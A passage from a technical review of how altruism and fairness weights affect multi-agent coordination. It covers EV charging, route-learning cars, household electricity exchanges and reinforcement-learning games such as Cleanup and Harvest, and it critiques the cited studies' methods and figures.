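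The cars' own cost was 19% lower on average when they minimised the energy bill than when they evened out demand. Evening out demand requires some cars to charge at times when their drivers may want them, and 43% of the cars ended up with the most spread-out plan. The altruistic choice was less comfortable for drivers than their best plan. It still caused less discomfort than their existing habits, because all the plans favour hours when the car is seldom in use.

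Pournaras and colleagues measure fairness as 1 minus the standard deviation of own cost and report values of about 0.996. These values are close to the maximum of 1 because own costs in this study are tiny. With all cars taking part in the cost-saving scheme, the mean own cost was 0.00197 and the standard deviation was about 0.004, twice the mean. Jain's index for such a distribution is only about 0.2, because a minority of drivers had nearly all the discomfort.

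### Choosing a charging station

*Resilient Charging Infrastructure via Decentralized Coordination of Electric Vehicles at Scale* (Qin, Sorici and colleagues, 2025) varies the altruism of drivers choosing among 91 public charging stations in Paris, each with three slots. The simulated demand follows a year of charging records from South Korea, with about 180 requests a day. In the basic scenario, half the slots are out of order, and cars that need charging within the same two hours coordinate through I-EPOS.

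A driver's own cost is the distance to a station plus the queue there at the start of the two hours. The group cost is the root mean square of the stations' queuing times, so one very long queue counts for more than several short ones. The drivers face a social dilemma because the queue they see may change before they arrive. In an example by Qin and colleagues, two drivers see at 10:00 that a station is free. The first arrives at once and charges for 30 minutes, so the second, who arrives at 10:10, has to wait for 20 minutes.

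When slots were scarce, raising *a* from 0 to 0.75 cut queuing time by 84% and total waiting time, which includes the drive, by 38%. Drivers travelled farther but saved more time in the queue than they lost on the road. Full altruism was worse, because drivers who ignored distance drove too far. In the basic scenario, the best levels of *a* were between 0.5 and 0.75. When most slots worked, selfish drivers with *a* between 0 and 0.25 did well, since there was little queuing to avoid.

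Only full altruism thus made trips faster in the four-city study, but it was a mistake in the Paris study. One reason is that the Paris drivers' waiting time includes the drive to the station, but the group cost counts only queues, so a driver at a = 1 ignores part of what the study measures. Distance also predicts the length of a drive well, whereas the own costs in the four cities predicted trip times poorly. Finally, the two costs in the Paris study are closer in size, so intermediate levels of a have a visible effect.

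The best level of altruism depends on how scarce charging slots are, so Qin and colleagues let an operator recommend a level to each driver. The recommended weight on the driver's own cost is proportional to the number of free slots within the driver's range divided by the expected number of requests, so drivers become more altruistic as slots run short. Waits were shorter with these recommendations than with a fixed level of 0.5 for everyone.

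Qin and colleagues also tested what happens if drivers ignore the recommendation and act selfishly. The average wait grew by 10 minutes as the selfish share rose from zero to 99%, then surged at 100%. The surge may come mostly from losing coordination, because the 100% case also switches off I-EPOS and each driver takes the station that looks best. One percent of 180 drivers is about two people, and it would be surprising if two altruists a day made such a difference. An altruist high in the tree can also refuse changes proposed by selfish drivers below, which gives a few altruists more influence than they would have on a road.

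Qin and colleagues argue that selfish drivers have a natural incentive to cooperate because each can save about 18 minutes. That figure matches the difference between a day when everyone coordinates and a day when nobody does, so it doesn't show that a single driver would gain by cooperating. In a social dilemma, a single driver typically wouldn't gain from it.

The simulated cars start at charging stations, in proportion to how busy each station is, and travel at constant speed. The stations are close together, so detours are short. The trade-off would probably be less favourable to altruism in a region where the next station is 20 kilometres away.

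### Self-driving cars that learn their routes

In other recent simulations, cars learn by trial and error instead of coordinating through a tree. Each day a car picks a route and receives a reward, and it gradually shifts towards routes that have brought high rewards. A selfish car's reward is the negative of its travel time. To make the car more altruistic, researchers also subtract β times the delay it causes to others. They measure this delay by rerunning the same day without the car and comparing everyone else's travel times.

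Here β is the altruism level, because an agent at level a in effect minimises its own cost plus a times everyone else's. Subtracting the travel times others would have without the car doesn't affect its choices, because those times don't depend on its route. The formula allows β to exceed 1, which would describe a car that gives others' travel times more weight than its own.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a version of this reward in a small network with two routes. Traffic on the shorter route has to give way at a junction, and traffic on the slightly longer one has priority. They trained the self-driving cars with three common learning methods. Compared with selfish training, counting the delay to all other drivers shortened the self-driving cars' trips by 7% to 12% and the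 human drivers' trips by 21% to 26%. This version of the reward limits the influence of any single large delay, so its weight is only roughly comparable to *a*.

Nobody had to sacrifice anything for these gains, because Psarou and colleagues designed the network so that the selfish equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group. Fully informed selfish drivers would have found it, but the selfish learning cars didn't, because each was trying out routes while the others kept changing theirs. Altruism helped by giving the cars a clearer signal to learn from. Psarou and colleagues also report shorter trips with the social reward on the street network of Saint-Arnoult, a French town.

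Real road networks usually do contain a conflict between the driver's interest and the group's. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France, replacing some human drivers with self-driving cars after the humans had settled into their routes. In Ingolstadt, with 40% self-driving cars, selfish training made the other vehicles' trips 1.7% longer. When the reward included the delay to others, the increase was 1.1%. The self-driving cars' own trips also became shorter, probably because each gains when the others avoid delaying it.

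Higher altruism weights helped human drivers even more, but lengthened the self-driving cars' trips and the average trip across all traffic. In theory, a car with β = 1 that knew the effect of every route would never choose one that raises total travel time. Noise may explain the difference, because the delay that one car causes is the sum of many small differences between two simulated days, and a high weight makes this sum the largest part of what the car learns from.

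Measuring the delay also takes many extra simulations, four million for 400 self-driving cars trained over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues reduced this number by computing the delay only for the cars whose choice of route affects total travel time most. The other cars trained selfishly, and travel times were similar to those when every car had the social reward. A few well-placed altruists may therefore be enough, as they were in the town with four cars.

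In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), a "social" car gives half the weight to its own travel time and half to the average travel time of all surrounding traffic. Because the second half goes to an average, as in Chen and Kempe's model, the car is far less altruistic than its label or a weight of one half suggests.

In the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations, the human drivers stopped adapting once the self-driving cars arrived and kept choosing among their routes with the same probabilities, even if a faster one became available. The results therefore leave out selfish drivers filling the space that altruists give up, which caused the harm on Brown's three roads.

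## Simulations of electricity use, shared bicycles and drones

Agents that smooth electricity demand can still leave a peak high enough to cause a blackout. In the simulations of traffic and charging, agents lowered the group cost as far as they could, but they did not have to reach a particular level. Engineers call such a goal a soft constraint. A hard constraint is a limit that the group must not break, such as the capacity of a power line or the number of parking places at a bicycle station. It can apply to the agents' combined use of the resource or to a cost, such as their average discomfort.

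### Keeping the group within a limit

Majumdar and colleagues added hard limits to I-EPOS, a procedure in which agents arranged in a tree revise their choices over repeated rounds. From the second round on, each agent uses the group's total from the previous round to discard any plan that would push the total past a limit. It then chooses among the remaining plans by its usual objective. Agents can always return to their previous round's choices, so a group that has met its limits never breaks them later.

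The first round is harder because an agent knows only what the agents below it have chosen. By the time the root chooses, every plan it has may break a limit. Agents therefore start with the plan that leaves the most room, measured by adding up the distances between the plan's values and the limits. If the group still breaks a limit, the agents take new positions in the tree and start again.

Suppose the three agents with day and night plans may together use at most 9 units by day. Their cautious choices are [2, 7], [1, 3] and [3, 5], which total [6, 15], a gap of 9. If all three are full altruists (a = 1) and C switches first, the totals become [9, 12], and the gap of 3 is the smallest the limit allows. If A switches first, the totals become [7, 13], and the gap stays at 6 because a switch by B or C would break the limit. Without the limit, the group could reach a gap of 0 with total own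 costs of 8, compared with 11 at [9, 12], so even the best permitted outcome is worse for both the group and the agents' comfort. If the limit of 9 also applied at night, none of the eight combinations would meet it, however altruistic the agents were.

The cautious rule helps only in time slots that have a limit on one side. If a slot has both an upper and a lower limit, a plan that moves away from one moves equally far towards the other. The two distances then always add up to the same number, so the slot has no influence on the first choice.

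Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with 1,000 agents each. They ran each simulation 200 times, with the agents in different positions in the tree. Households chose when to use electricity, cyclists chose between trips, and drones chose which parts of a city to observe. The households and cyclists tried to even out the load over time slots or stations, and the drones tried to collect a target amount of data from each area.

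The first tests used full altruists and three increasingly strict sets of limits on combined use. For the drones, an upper limit could represent a no-fly zone, and a lower limit could represent the minimum information needed to monitor a forest fire. Without hard limits, agents went outside these limits. Hard limits prevented this, but stricter ones raised the group cost, and fewer runs met them.

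### Expressing the loss as a change in altruism

Majumdar and colleagues then capped the agents' average own cost and calculated how much altruism would be equivalent to the cap. They call this amount the behavioural shift and compute it in five steps.

1. Run the agents without a cap at 41 levels of altruism, from a = 0 to a = 1 in steps of 0.025.
2. For each level, note the average own cost and run the agents again with that number as a cap.
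3. Record how much the group cost rises under the cap.
4. Find the level of altruism at which agents without a cap reach the same group cost.
5. Subtract this level from the original one.

In an invented example, agents at a = 0.8 have an average own cost of 0.3 and a group cost of 100. A cap of 0.3 raises the group cost to 140. Agents without a cap have the same group cost of 140 at a = 0.5, so the behavioural shift is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

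| Data set | Plans per agent | Extra altruism needed to offset the cap | Runs that met the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10 | 44.29% on average | 54.45% |
| Bicycles | 1 to 24 | almost a complete shift from selfish to altruistic | 19.44% |
| Drones | 64 | none; the group did better with the cap | 61.21% |

If 44.29% is an average difference on the scale from 0 to 1, it is close to the maximum of 50%, because a group at altruism level a can fall by at most a, and the average level is 0.5. In that case, capped households performed almost as badly as selfish ones at most levels of altruism.

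The figure comes from finding a less altruistic group that does equally badly without a cap. The method doesn't test whether making the capped group more altruistic would remove the loss. It might not, because more altruistic agents normally lower the group cost by accepting more discomfort, and the cap limits average discomfort.

The loss also seems to come more from the search than from the cap itself. Each cap equals the average own cost that the agents had reached without one, so it still permitted the earlier outcome, or one close to it, and a perfect optimiser would have lost little or nothing. I-EPOS lost more because the cautious first round gave it a different starting point and the discarded plans closed off some routes to better outcomes, as happened to the three agents when A moved first. The drones' gain supports this explanation, since a cap can't improve the best achievable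 outcome but can, by chance, lead an imperfect search to a better result than it would otherwise find.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the differences between the data sets mainly to the number of plans. An agent with 64 plans is more likely to find one that fits within the limits, and an agent with only one plan can't adjust at all. Most cyclists may have had fewer plans than the maximum of 24, but the number of plans can't be the whole explanation because the data sets also differ in their goals and in what discomfort means.

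Whether a run met the cap depended strongly on altruism. Every household run met it when a was at least 0.75, and every drone run did when a was at least 0.525. If the reported rates are averages over all 41 levels, runs below these thresholds met the cap about 38% of the time for households and 24% for drones. The cap is tighter for selfish agents because it equals their low average discomfort, so almost none of them can take an inconvenient plan. An operator can reshuffle the tree and try again, but at a success rate of 19.44% this would take about five attempts on average.

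The bicycle results also rest on trip records from Hubway, a system that was in Boston, although both Majumdar and colleagues and Nikolíc and colleagues place it in Paris. MAPC's *Hubway Data Challenge Winners* describes the release of half a million trip records in Boston. The records don't identify riders. According to the transport website Mobility Lab, they give a registered member's ZIP code, birth year and sex, and Nikolíc and colleagues treat all trips with the same three details as those of one person. An agent may therefore combine several people. Its plans are trips that these people made, so switching plans can mean cycling somewhere else entirely. We can therefore infer little from an almost complete shift to altruism among such agents about how far a real cyclist would have to walk to another station.

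### Giving unfairness its own weight

Even with a cap on average discomfort, a few agents can bear most of it. Nikolíc and colleagues therefore let agents weigh unfairness as well as group cost and the average of the agents' own costs. They measure unfairness by the standard deviation of those own costs.

The fairness weight is separate from the altruism level because the fairest outcome is not always the best one for the group. For example, suppose the three agents with day and night plans ignore their own costs, put a weight α on unfairness and put the remaining weight on the gap between day and night. The combination of plans with the lowest weighted cost then depends on α.

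| Fairness weight α | Best totals | Gap | Own costs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.68 | [10, 10] | 0 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.94 |
| 0.68 to 0.91 | [11, 12] | 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 0.47 |
| above 0.91 | [7, 13] | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

In the middle range, the group accepts a small gap and halves the unfairness. Above 0.91, it returns to the outcome that selfish agents would choose, which is perfectly fair because nobody makes a sacrifice.

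An agent can't calculate the standard deviation directly, since it doesn't know the others' costs. Nikolíc and colleagues show that it needs only the number of agents N and two running sums. If k is the sum of all own costs and K is the sum of their squares, then

standard deviation = √(K/N − (k/N)²).

For own costs of 2, 2 and 4, k is 8 and K is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24, so the formula gives an unfairness of √(8 − 7.11), or 0.94. Agents already pass k through the tree to calculate average own cost, so they only have to add K to the same messages. If an agent considers a plan that would raise its own cost from 2 to 4, it adds 2 to k and 12 to K and can immediately calculate how the switch would affect unfairness. Pournaras (2020), in *Collective Learning*, had already defined unfairness using these two sums, and Nikolíc and colleagues supply the derivation and the tests.

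The same sums give Jain's index, k² / (N × K), but not the Gini coefficient, which depends on the differences between individual agents.

### What the fairness weight achieved

Nikolíc and colleagues used the household data, the bicycle data and a synthetic data set in which each of 1,000 agents had 16 plans, with costs to the agent from 0 to 15. They varied the weights in steps of 0.01, which gives 5,151 combinations. With half the weight on group cost and half on unfairness, group cost levelled off after 10 to 15 rounds in the household and synthetic data. Unfairness fell sharply in the household data but hardly changed in the bicycle and synthetic data.

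The differences are clearest when agents pursue only one goal. When they minimised only group cost, some had much more discomfort than others. When they minimised only their own cost, discomfort was equal but nobody coordinated. When they minimised only unfairness, discomfort was much more even than under group cost alone, and the group kept much of its efficiency. Nikolíc and colleagues illustrate this with diagrams of 100 agents but give no figures for how much efficiency remained.

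Surprisingly, agents who ignored group cost preserved efficiency. The way the household data assign discomfort may explain this. Each household's preferred plan is its original pattern of use, with an own cost of 0. Three other plans swap 15 pairs of values, three swap 30 pairs, and three shuffle the whole day. Their own costs are 1 − 1/15, 1 − 1/30 and 1 − 1/144, or about 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. Any departure from the preferred plan therefore has an own cost nearly as high as that of the worst plan.

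With such costs, discomfort is almost equal if either every household keeps its preferred plan or every household gives it up. If households chose evenly among their ten plans, a tenth would have no discomfort, the average own cost would be 0.87 and the standard deviation 0.29. If that tenth also gave up their preferred plans, the standard deviation would drop to about 0.02, but the average own cost would rise to 0.96. The distribution would be fairer only because the comfortable households were worse off. This could explain the results for households, since agents who have all given up their preferred plans can still use their nine other plans to spread the load. Agents would then need to put some weight on own cost as well as fairness to avoid levelling down.

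Many of the 5,151 combinations of weights give similar results, because group cost dominates until its weight is close to zero. The trade-off responds best to changes in the weights when those of own cost and unfairness add up to between 0.9 and 1, as they do in 1,056 combinations. Dividing each cost by its typical size before applying the weights would spread the trade-off more evenly across the combinations.

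Nikolíc and colleagues also looked for combinations at which no cost could fall without another rising. In the bicycle data, they found only 17, and most had similar costs, so the weights hardly mattered. In the household data, these combinations differed mainly in unfairness. In the synthetic data, they varied widely in both unfairness and group cost.

The paper is inconsistent about the bicycle data. Its results section describes discomfort as evenly spread among cyclists from the start, with little room for improvement, but its conclusion uses the bicycle data as the prominent example of a few agents bearing too much. The first account fits the flat unfairness curve better, so the household data are safer evidence that a fairness weight can matter.

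In every run, all agents had the same weights. Real households would differ, and a household that cares about fairness might compensate for neighbours who don't. Nikolíc and colleagues leave two questions to future work: how mixed groups behave, and whether fairer outcomes would make people more willing to accept discomfort. The second question matters because they justify fairness partly by the risk that overburdened participants will leave.

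### Exchanging time slots among households

Agents can also reduce discomfort by trading after they have coordinated. In *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange*, Khalid and Pournaras apply this idea to the same household data, with 1,000 agents and 144 five-minute slots. The households first choose plans through I-EPOS. Each then looks for slots where its assigned use differs from its preferred use.

Suppose a household wants to use 4 units at six in the evening but has been assigned 1. A matching service finds another household whose plan has 4 units in that slot. The second household refuses if it also prefers 4, and otherwise the two swap. The service handles requests in the order they arrive, and trading stops when a full pass over all households produces no exchange.

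Households swap within one slot, so the group's total at six o'clock and the group cost don't change. They give up only amounts they didn't prefer. Households make all their sacrifices for the group in the first stage, and the swap restores some of the comfort they lost.

The rule can make a household worse off, although Khalid and Pournaras intend that no exchange should do so. If the second household preferred 3 units, it was off by 1 before the swap and is off by 2 afterwards. Khalid and Pournaras measure a household's own cost by the root mean square of such deviations, so the second household's discomfort rises. The first household also uses 3 more units over the day and the second 3 fewer, which may leave the second without enough electricity to finish a wash. Khalid and Pournaras acknowledge that real appliances run in cycles that a household can't divide, and that some uses can't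 move at all.

The exchange helped most when agents were fully altruistic in the first stage, since they had given up the most. More than 80% of them had room for improvement, and about 60% found a match. The average gain in comfort, defined as 1 minus a household's own cost, was 0.04 when 40% of the 1,000 households took part, 0.06 at 60% and 0.065 at 80%, so participation beyond 60% added little. The exchange didn't change the group cost at any level of altruism.

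As altruism fell, households got more of what they wanted in the first stage and had less reason to trade. At a = 0.25, households near the root of the tree had almost ideal comfort, while those at the bottom had fewer chances to improve theirs. Who benefited depended on position in the tree, not generosity. Khalid and Pournaras regard a = 0.7 as the best compromise. Reducing altruism to that level clearly improved comfort and raised group cost only slightly. Below it, comfort rose more slowly and group cost faster. These altruism levels follow their formula, in which β is the weight on own cost, although their table of symbols gives β the opposite meaning.

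### Two measures, opposite answers

Khalid and Pournaras measured fairness with both the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient of discomfort. As agents became more selfish, the group became fairer by standard deviation, which fell, but less fair by Gini coefficient, which rose.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose five of ten altruistic households have a discomfort of 0.2 and the other five have 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.1 and the Gini coefficient is 0.17. If the households become selfish, nine may have no discomfort and one may have 0.2. No household is less comfortable than before, and the standard deviation falls to 0.06. But the Gini coefficient rises to 0.9 because one household now has all the discomfort, and the coefficient measures how concentrated discomfort is, regardless of the total.

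Exchanging slots lowered the standard deviation, and at most levels of altruism it also lowered the Gini coefficient. Changing the altruism level improved only one of these two measures of fairness. The improvement in the Gini coefficient was limited when agents were highly selfish, because few of them traded.

### Favours in place of an altruism weight

Khalid and Pournaras assume households will follow the exchange rules. In *Incentivising Prosocial Behaviour in Community Energy Using Multi-agent Systems*, Brooks, Powers and Borg (2025) ask whether self-interested households would choose to cooperate. Their agents have no altruism weight. In the basic version, 96 households each want electricity in four of the day's 24 hours, and the system assigns them hours at random. Every hour has room for 16 households, so use is already even over the day and trading affects only satisfaction, the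 share of wanted hours a household receives.

A selfish agent accepts a swap only if it gains an hour it wants. A social agent also accepts a swap that brings it nothing, if the other household has done it a favour before and the swap doesn't reduce its own comfort that day by taking away an hour it wants. It then counts the favour as repaid.

When all agents were selfish, average satisfaction stayed at about 0.68. When all were social, it was 0.70 after one day and 0.83 after 100 days, once they had built up favours. The highest possible average was 0.85.

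Brooks and colleagues then started with half the agents selfish and half social, and let them imitate more satisfied neighbours at the end of each day. When households were equally likely to want any hour, the social strategy took over in all 100 runs. With usage patterns from a British survey of 250 households, it took over in only 56, because many households wanted the same hours, which left fewer useful swaps. Satisfaction reached 0.72, almost the maximum possible, in runs where the social strategy took over, compared with 0.58 where the selfish strategy did.

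*A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (2020) compared social agents that kept track of favours with social agents that did not. Even without tracking, a group made up only of social agents did better than a selfish group. But once agents could copy the strategies of those doing better, social agents outcompeted selfish ones only if they tracked favours, because otherwise selfish agents could receive help without returning it. Some of this exploitation remained in the 2025 simulations, since an agent that turned selfish could still receive help in return for favours it had done earlier.

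Community size had a large effect. The last column below shows the average satisfaction in social and selfish runs, weighted by how often each type occurred.

| Households | Runs won by the social strategy | Satisfaction in those runs | Satisfaction when selfishness won | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 84 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 72 | 82 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 96 | 56 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
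| 192 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In a small community, the same households meet often enough to repay each other, but they have fewer hours to trade. A large community offers more possible swaps, but favours build up slowly and selfish behaviour usually takes over first. Brooks and colleagues tested eight community sizes, and 72 households gave the highest average over all runs. A larger community could therefore do better by splitting into trading groups of about that size.

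It also helps if members want electricity at different hours. When half of the 96 households followed the usage pattern of single pensioners and half that of younger people living alone, the social strategy won 90 of 100 runs, and satisfaction in those runs rose to 0.75.

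## Reinforcement learning experiments on common resources

An agent in I-EPOS chooses from a short list of plans and knows how much each would burden it. A learning agent has to discover what it can do and what its actions lead to. In reinforcement learning, the method the self-driving cars used to learn their routes, an agent gradually learns to repeat the actions that earn high rewards. Its policy is the resulting rule for what to do in each situation. Learning agents may fail to cooperate because cooperation doesn't increase their reward at their altruism level a, or because it would but they haven't discovered this.

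### Mixing the others' rewards into an agent's own

To train an agent at altruism level a, researchers replace its reward at each step with

own reward + a × sum of the others' rewards.

This is the usual objective, expressed in payoffs instead of costs. When a = 1, all agents receive the same reward, often called a team reward.

Suppose an agent gives up three apples to clean a river, and the clean river lets six other agents eat two more apples each. Cleaning changes the agent's mixed reward by 12a − 3, which is positive if a is above 1/4. But the agent has to learn from experience that cleaning leads to the twelve extra apples, which appear later and are mixed in with apples that the others would have eaten anyway.

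### Cleanup and Harvest

Most experiments use two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up steadily, and an agent earns nothing while removing it, so each agent does better if another one cleans. In Harvest, an apple regrows faster when there are more apples around it. If agents pick a patch bare, nothing grows there again until the game restarts, so each agent has to leave some apples that another agent might take.

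*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) trained selfish agents in an early version of Harvest and introduced several measures that later studies adopted. Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode (one play of the game), sustainability is about 500 if agents collect rewards steadily throughout, and about 100 if they steadily strip the map over the first 200 steps.

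For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were poor at finding apples, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at it that they emptied the map early in each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The total recovered after about 1,500 episodes because agents learned to use a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps. They fired it to keep rivals away from apples, and with fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples could regrow. Efficiency ended slightly above its original level. Without the beam, agents harvested much less sustainably. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others. Inequality was higher on maps with areas that agents could close off.

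Selfish agents can also sustain a shared resource without force if there are few of them. In a 2025 study, Willis and colleagues added selfish learning agents to Harvest one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven did not. An agent that strips a patch bears roughly a quarter of the loss in a group of four and a seventh in a group of seven, so the temptation to strip it grows with group size.

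### Earlier ways of making learners care about others

Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. The agent receives

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of it) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others),

where each agent's position is a running total of its recent rewards that gradually fades. This is a concern for fairness rather than altruism, since an agent that is behind gains when the others lose. A dislike of being ahead gives agents in Cleanup a reason to share the work. In Harvest, a dislike of being behind gives them a reason to fire at those who take more.

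Recent results with this method are mixed. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found that agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating apples in Cleanup. Eating an apple puts an agent well ahead of a cleaner on the running total, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat too. The penalty for being ahead recurs at every step until the running total fades. If the total fades by 5% per step, the lead from one apple sums to 20 units over time, so for an agent already ahead of everyone, any β above 0.05 makes eating it a loss. In Harvest, where a hit from the beam subtracted 50 from its target's reward, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total reward was −1,935.

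McKee and colleagues (2020) borrowed social value orientation from psychology. In its simplest form, an agent with orientation angle φ maximises cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the average reward of the others. At 0 degrees the agent is selfish, and at 45 degrees the two parts have equal weight. In a group of n agents, the weight on each other agent's reward, relative to the agent's own, is a = tan φ / (n − 1), so 45 degrees means full altruism (a = 1) for two agents but only a = 1/4 for five. McKee and colleagues also studied groups whose members had different orientations.

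*Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) is about agents that share a goal but also have their own preferences. Xu and colleagues list it among methods that promote fairness by reshaping rewards. They object that such methods often work only in the game they were designed for and reward fairness at each moment rather than over a whole episode.

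### Seven agents in Cleanup

In February 2026, Xu and colleagues tested their logarithmic version of altruism in Cleanup. Seven agents, each with its own neural networks, started at random positions and could see only a small area around themselves. Episodes lasted 100 steps. All agents were full altruists (a = 1), and the experiment compared two definitions of the group's result.

| What the full altruists maximised | Apples per episode | Who harvested | Gini coefficient |
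|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of rewards | about 40 | two of the seven | near 0.8 |
| Sum of logarithms (proportional fairness) | about 120 | all seven, in similar amounts | low |

Under the plain sum, the other five agents cleaned the river or did nothing. If the two harvesters had eaten equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would have been 5/7, or 0.71, so one of them probably ate much more than the other. The logarithmic group was fairer and three times as productive.

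The two groups differed only in how they weighed one another's gains. A standard learner adjusts its policy according to each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the learner expected. The logarithmic version divides each agent's advantage by the total reward that agent expects from the start of the episode. An extra apple therefore counts as 1/2 for an agent that expects two apples and as 1/20 for one that expects twenty.

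### Why a fully shared reward is hard to learn from

Full altruists did poorly at maximising a plain sum even though they all shared that goal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how the agents learn. At a = 1, an agent's reward rises whenever any agent eats an apple, regardless of what it is doing itself. An agent that stands in a corner while two others harvest well receives the same reward as they do, and may learn to stay there. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward. Researchers call an agent that becomes idle because of this problem a lazy agent.

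A rough calculation shows how the problem grows with altruism. Suppose the seven agents' apple counts vary independently from episode to episode, each with variance v, for reasons the learning agent can't influence. The variance of its mixed reward is then v + 6a²v. The number of trials needed to detect an effect of a given size is proportional to this variance, so a full altruist needs about seven times as many trials as a selfish agent to learn that eating an apple earns it 1. An agent with a = 0.7 needs about four times as many, and one with a = 0.2 only 1.2 times as many.

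An agent with low altruism, by contrast, easily learns what its own actions earn but has little reason to clean. An intermediate level of altruism can therefore do best, even though in theory the group's best outcome is always stable at a = 1.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic objective helps because dividing by expected reward weakens the signal from the other agents. The division also applies to the agent's own signal, so this explanation can't hold for every agent. It holds for an agent that eats little while others eat a lot, because its own apples count for more than theirs and it can easily learn to harvest.

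### The best level of altruism under proportional fairness

Xu and colleagues then varied the altruism level while keeping the logarithmic objective. Agents at a = 0.7 ate the most apples. Full altruists ate the fewest and shared them least evenly, and agents at a = 0.2 also ate fewer than those at a = 0.7. The Gini coefficient stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. With a second learning algorithm, a = 0.5 gave the best results, but training was so unstable that Xu and colleagues find these results difficult to interpret.

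The experiment provides little evidence about resources under real pressure. Xu and colleagues point out that apples regrow too quickly in their version for seven agents to create much scarcity. They deliberately kept episodes short to give agents who start near the orchard an advantage over those who start near the river. They have not proved that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and the better-performing one departs from their theory. They also suggest that newer algorithms might do better with the plain sum.

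Training was also short, at 300,000 steps, compared with 18 million for every stage of training in the 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues. If a shared reward mainly slows learning, the agents maximising the plain sum might have caught up given more training.

### The best level of altruism under the plain sum

Willis and colleagues used the plain sum and looked for the lowest altruism level at which selfish agents change their behavior. They began with seven agents that had learned to play selfishly, raised the share of reward that each passed to the others, and continued training at every level. The table converts their shares to a and shows the average total reward over five runs at the levels around each threshold.

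| Altruism level a | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | | 4,313 |

In Harvest, the total nearly doubled between a = 0.33 and a = 0.4, then stayed about the same. In Cleanup, it rose until a = 0.5. Willis and colleagues therefore place the threshold between 0.33 and 0.4 for Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 for Cleanup. The Cleanup estimate depends on their statistical test, which counts a level as worse if the p-value is below 0.1. The p-value for a = 0.4 was 0.06, so the usual limit of 0.05 would put the threshold no higher than 0.4.

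More altruism than that brought no further gain, and at very high levels one of the five runs in Cleanup became unstable. Willis and colleagues then trained new groups from agents that had only played alone. In both games, these groups did best at the threshold rather than with a team reward. Willis and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, suspect that an agent learns what its actions achieve more easily when it has a larger stake in its own reward.

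Groups that started from solitary players also learned to cooperate at altruism levels slightly below the threshold, though more slowly. Leaving a selfish equilibrium takes more altruism than avoiding one. The same pattern appeared in the prisoner's dilemma when mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both stable.

Even the best groups of seven agents in Harvest collected less together than a single agent did alone. With a team reward, all seven would therefore have been better off if six had stayed in an empty corner while the seventh harvested. Altruism removed the incentive to overharvest, but the agents still didn't learn to coordinate.

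Willis and colleagues also tried a third game, in which agents eat mushrooms that benefit either themselves or the group. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the agents' total reward in this game, which turned out not to be a social dilemma. Eating one type of mushroom makes more of that type grow, and a selfish agent gains in the long run if the others eat the types that benefit everyone. Mixing in the others' rewards only adds noise when self-interest already leads to the best outcome.

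*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) appears to contradict the finding that very high altruism is a handicap. Each agent in its experiments received its own reward plus 100 times the group's total, which corresponds to a = 0.99. Total reward, averaged over five runs, rose noticeably in both Cleanup and Harvest.

Their agents shared one neural network, however, while those of Xu and colleagues each had their own. With a shared network, every agent's experience trains the same policy, so one agent can't learn to stay idle while others learn to harvest. Xu and colleagues note that using a shared network in effect assumes natural cooperation. Full altruism may therefore work for identical programs but fail for programs that different owners train separately.

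Roesch and colleagues also extend Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level to two-player games that unfold over time. They look for critical states, in which the players' choice between a cooperative and a selfish policy forms a social dilemma. The selfishness level of the whole game is the highest level in any of these states. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a lone defector gets 4 in one state and 5 in another, cooperation requires a = 1/3 in the first state and a = 2/3 in the second, so the level of the whole game is 2/3. One rare opportunity for exploitation can therefore determine the level of an otherwise harmless game. Roesch and colleagues couldn't calculate the level for Cleanup or Harvest because the games are too complex, and chose the weight of 100 by hand.

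### Separate weights for altruism and fairness

Concern for others and concern for equality can also have separate weights. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this mainly with two agents. The paper has the format of a 2022 conference, although it appeared online in July 2026. Each agent maximises

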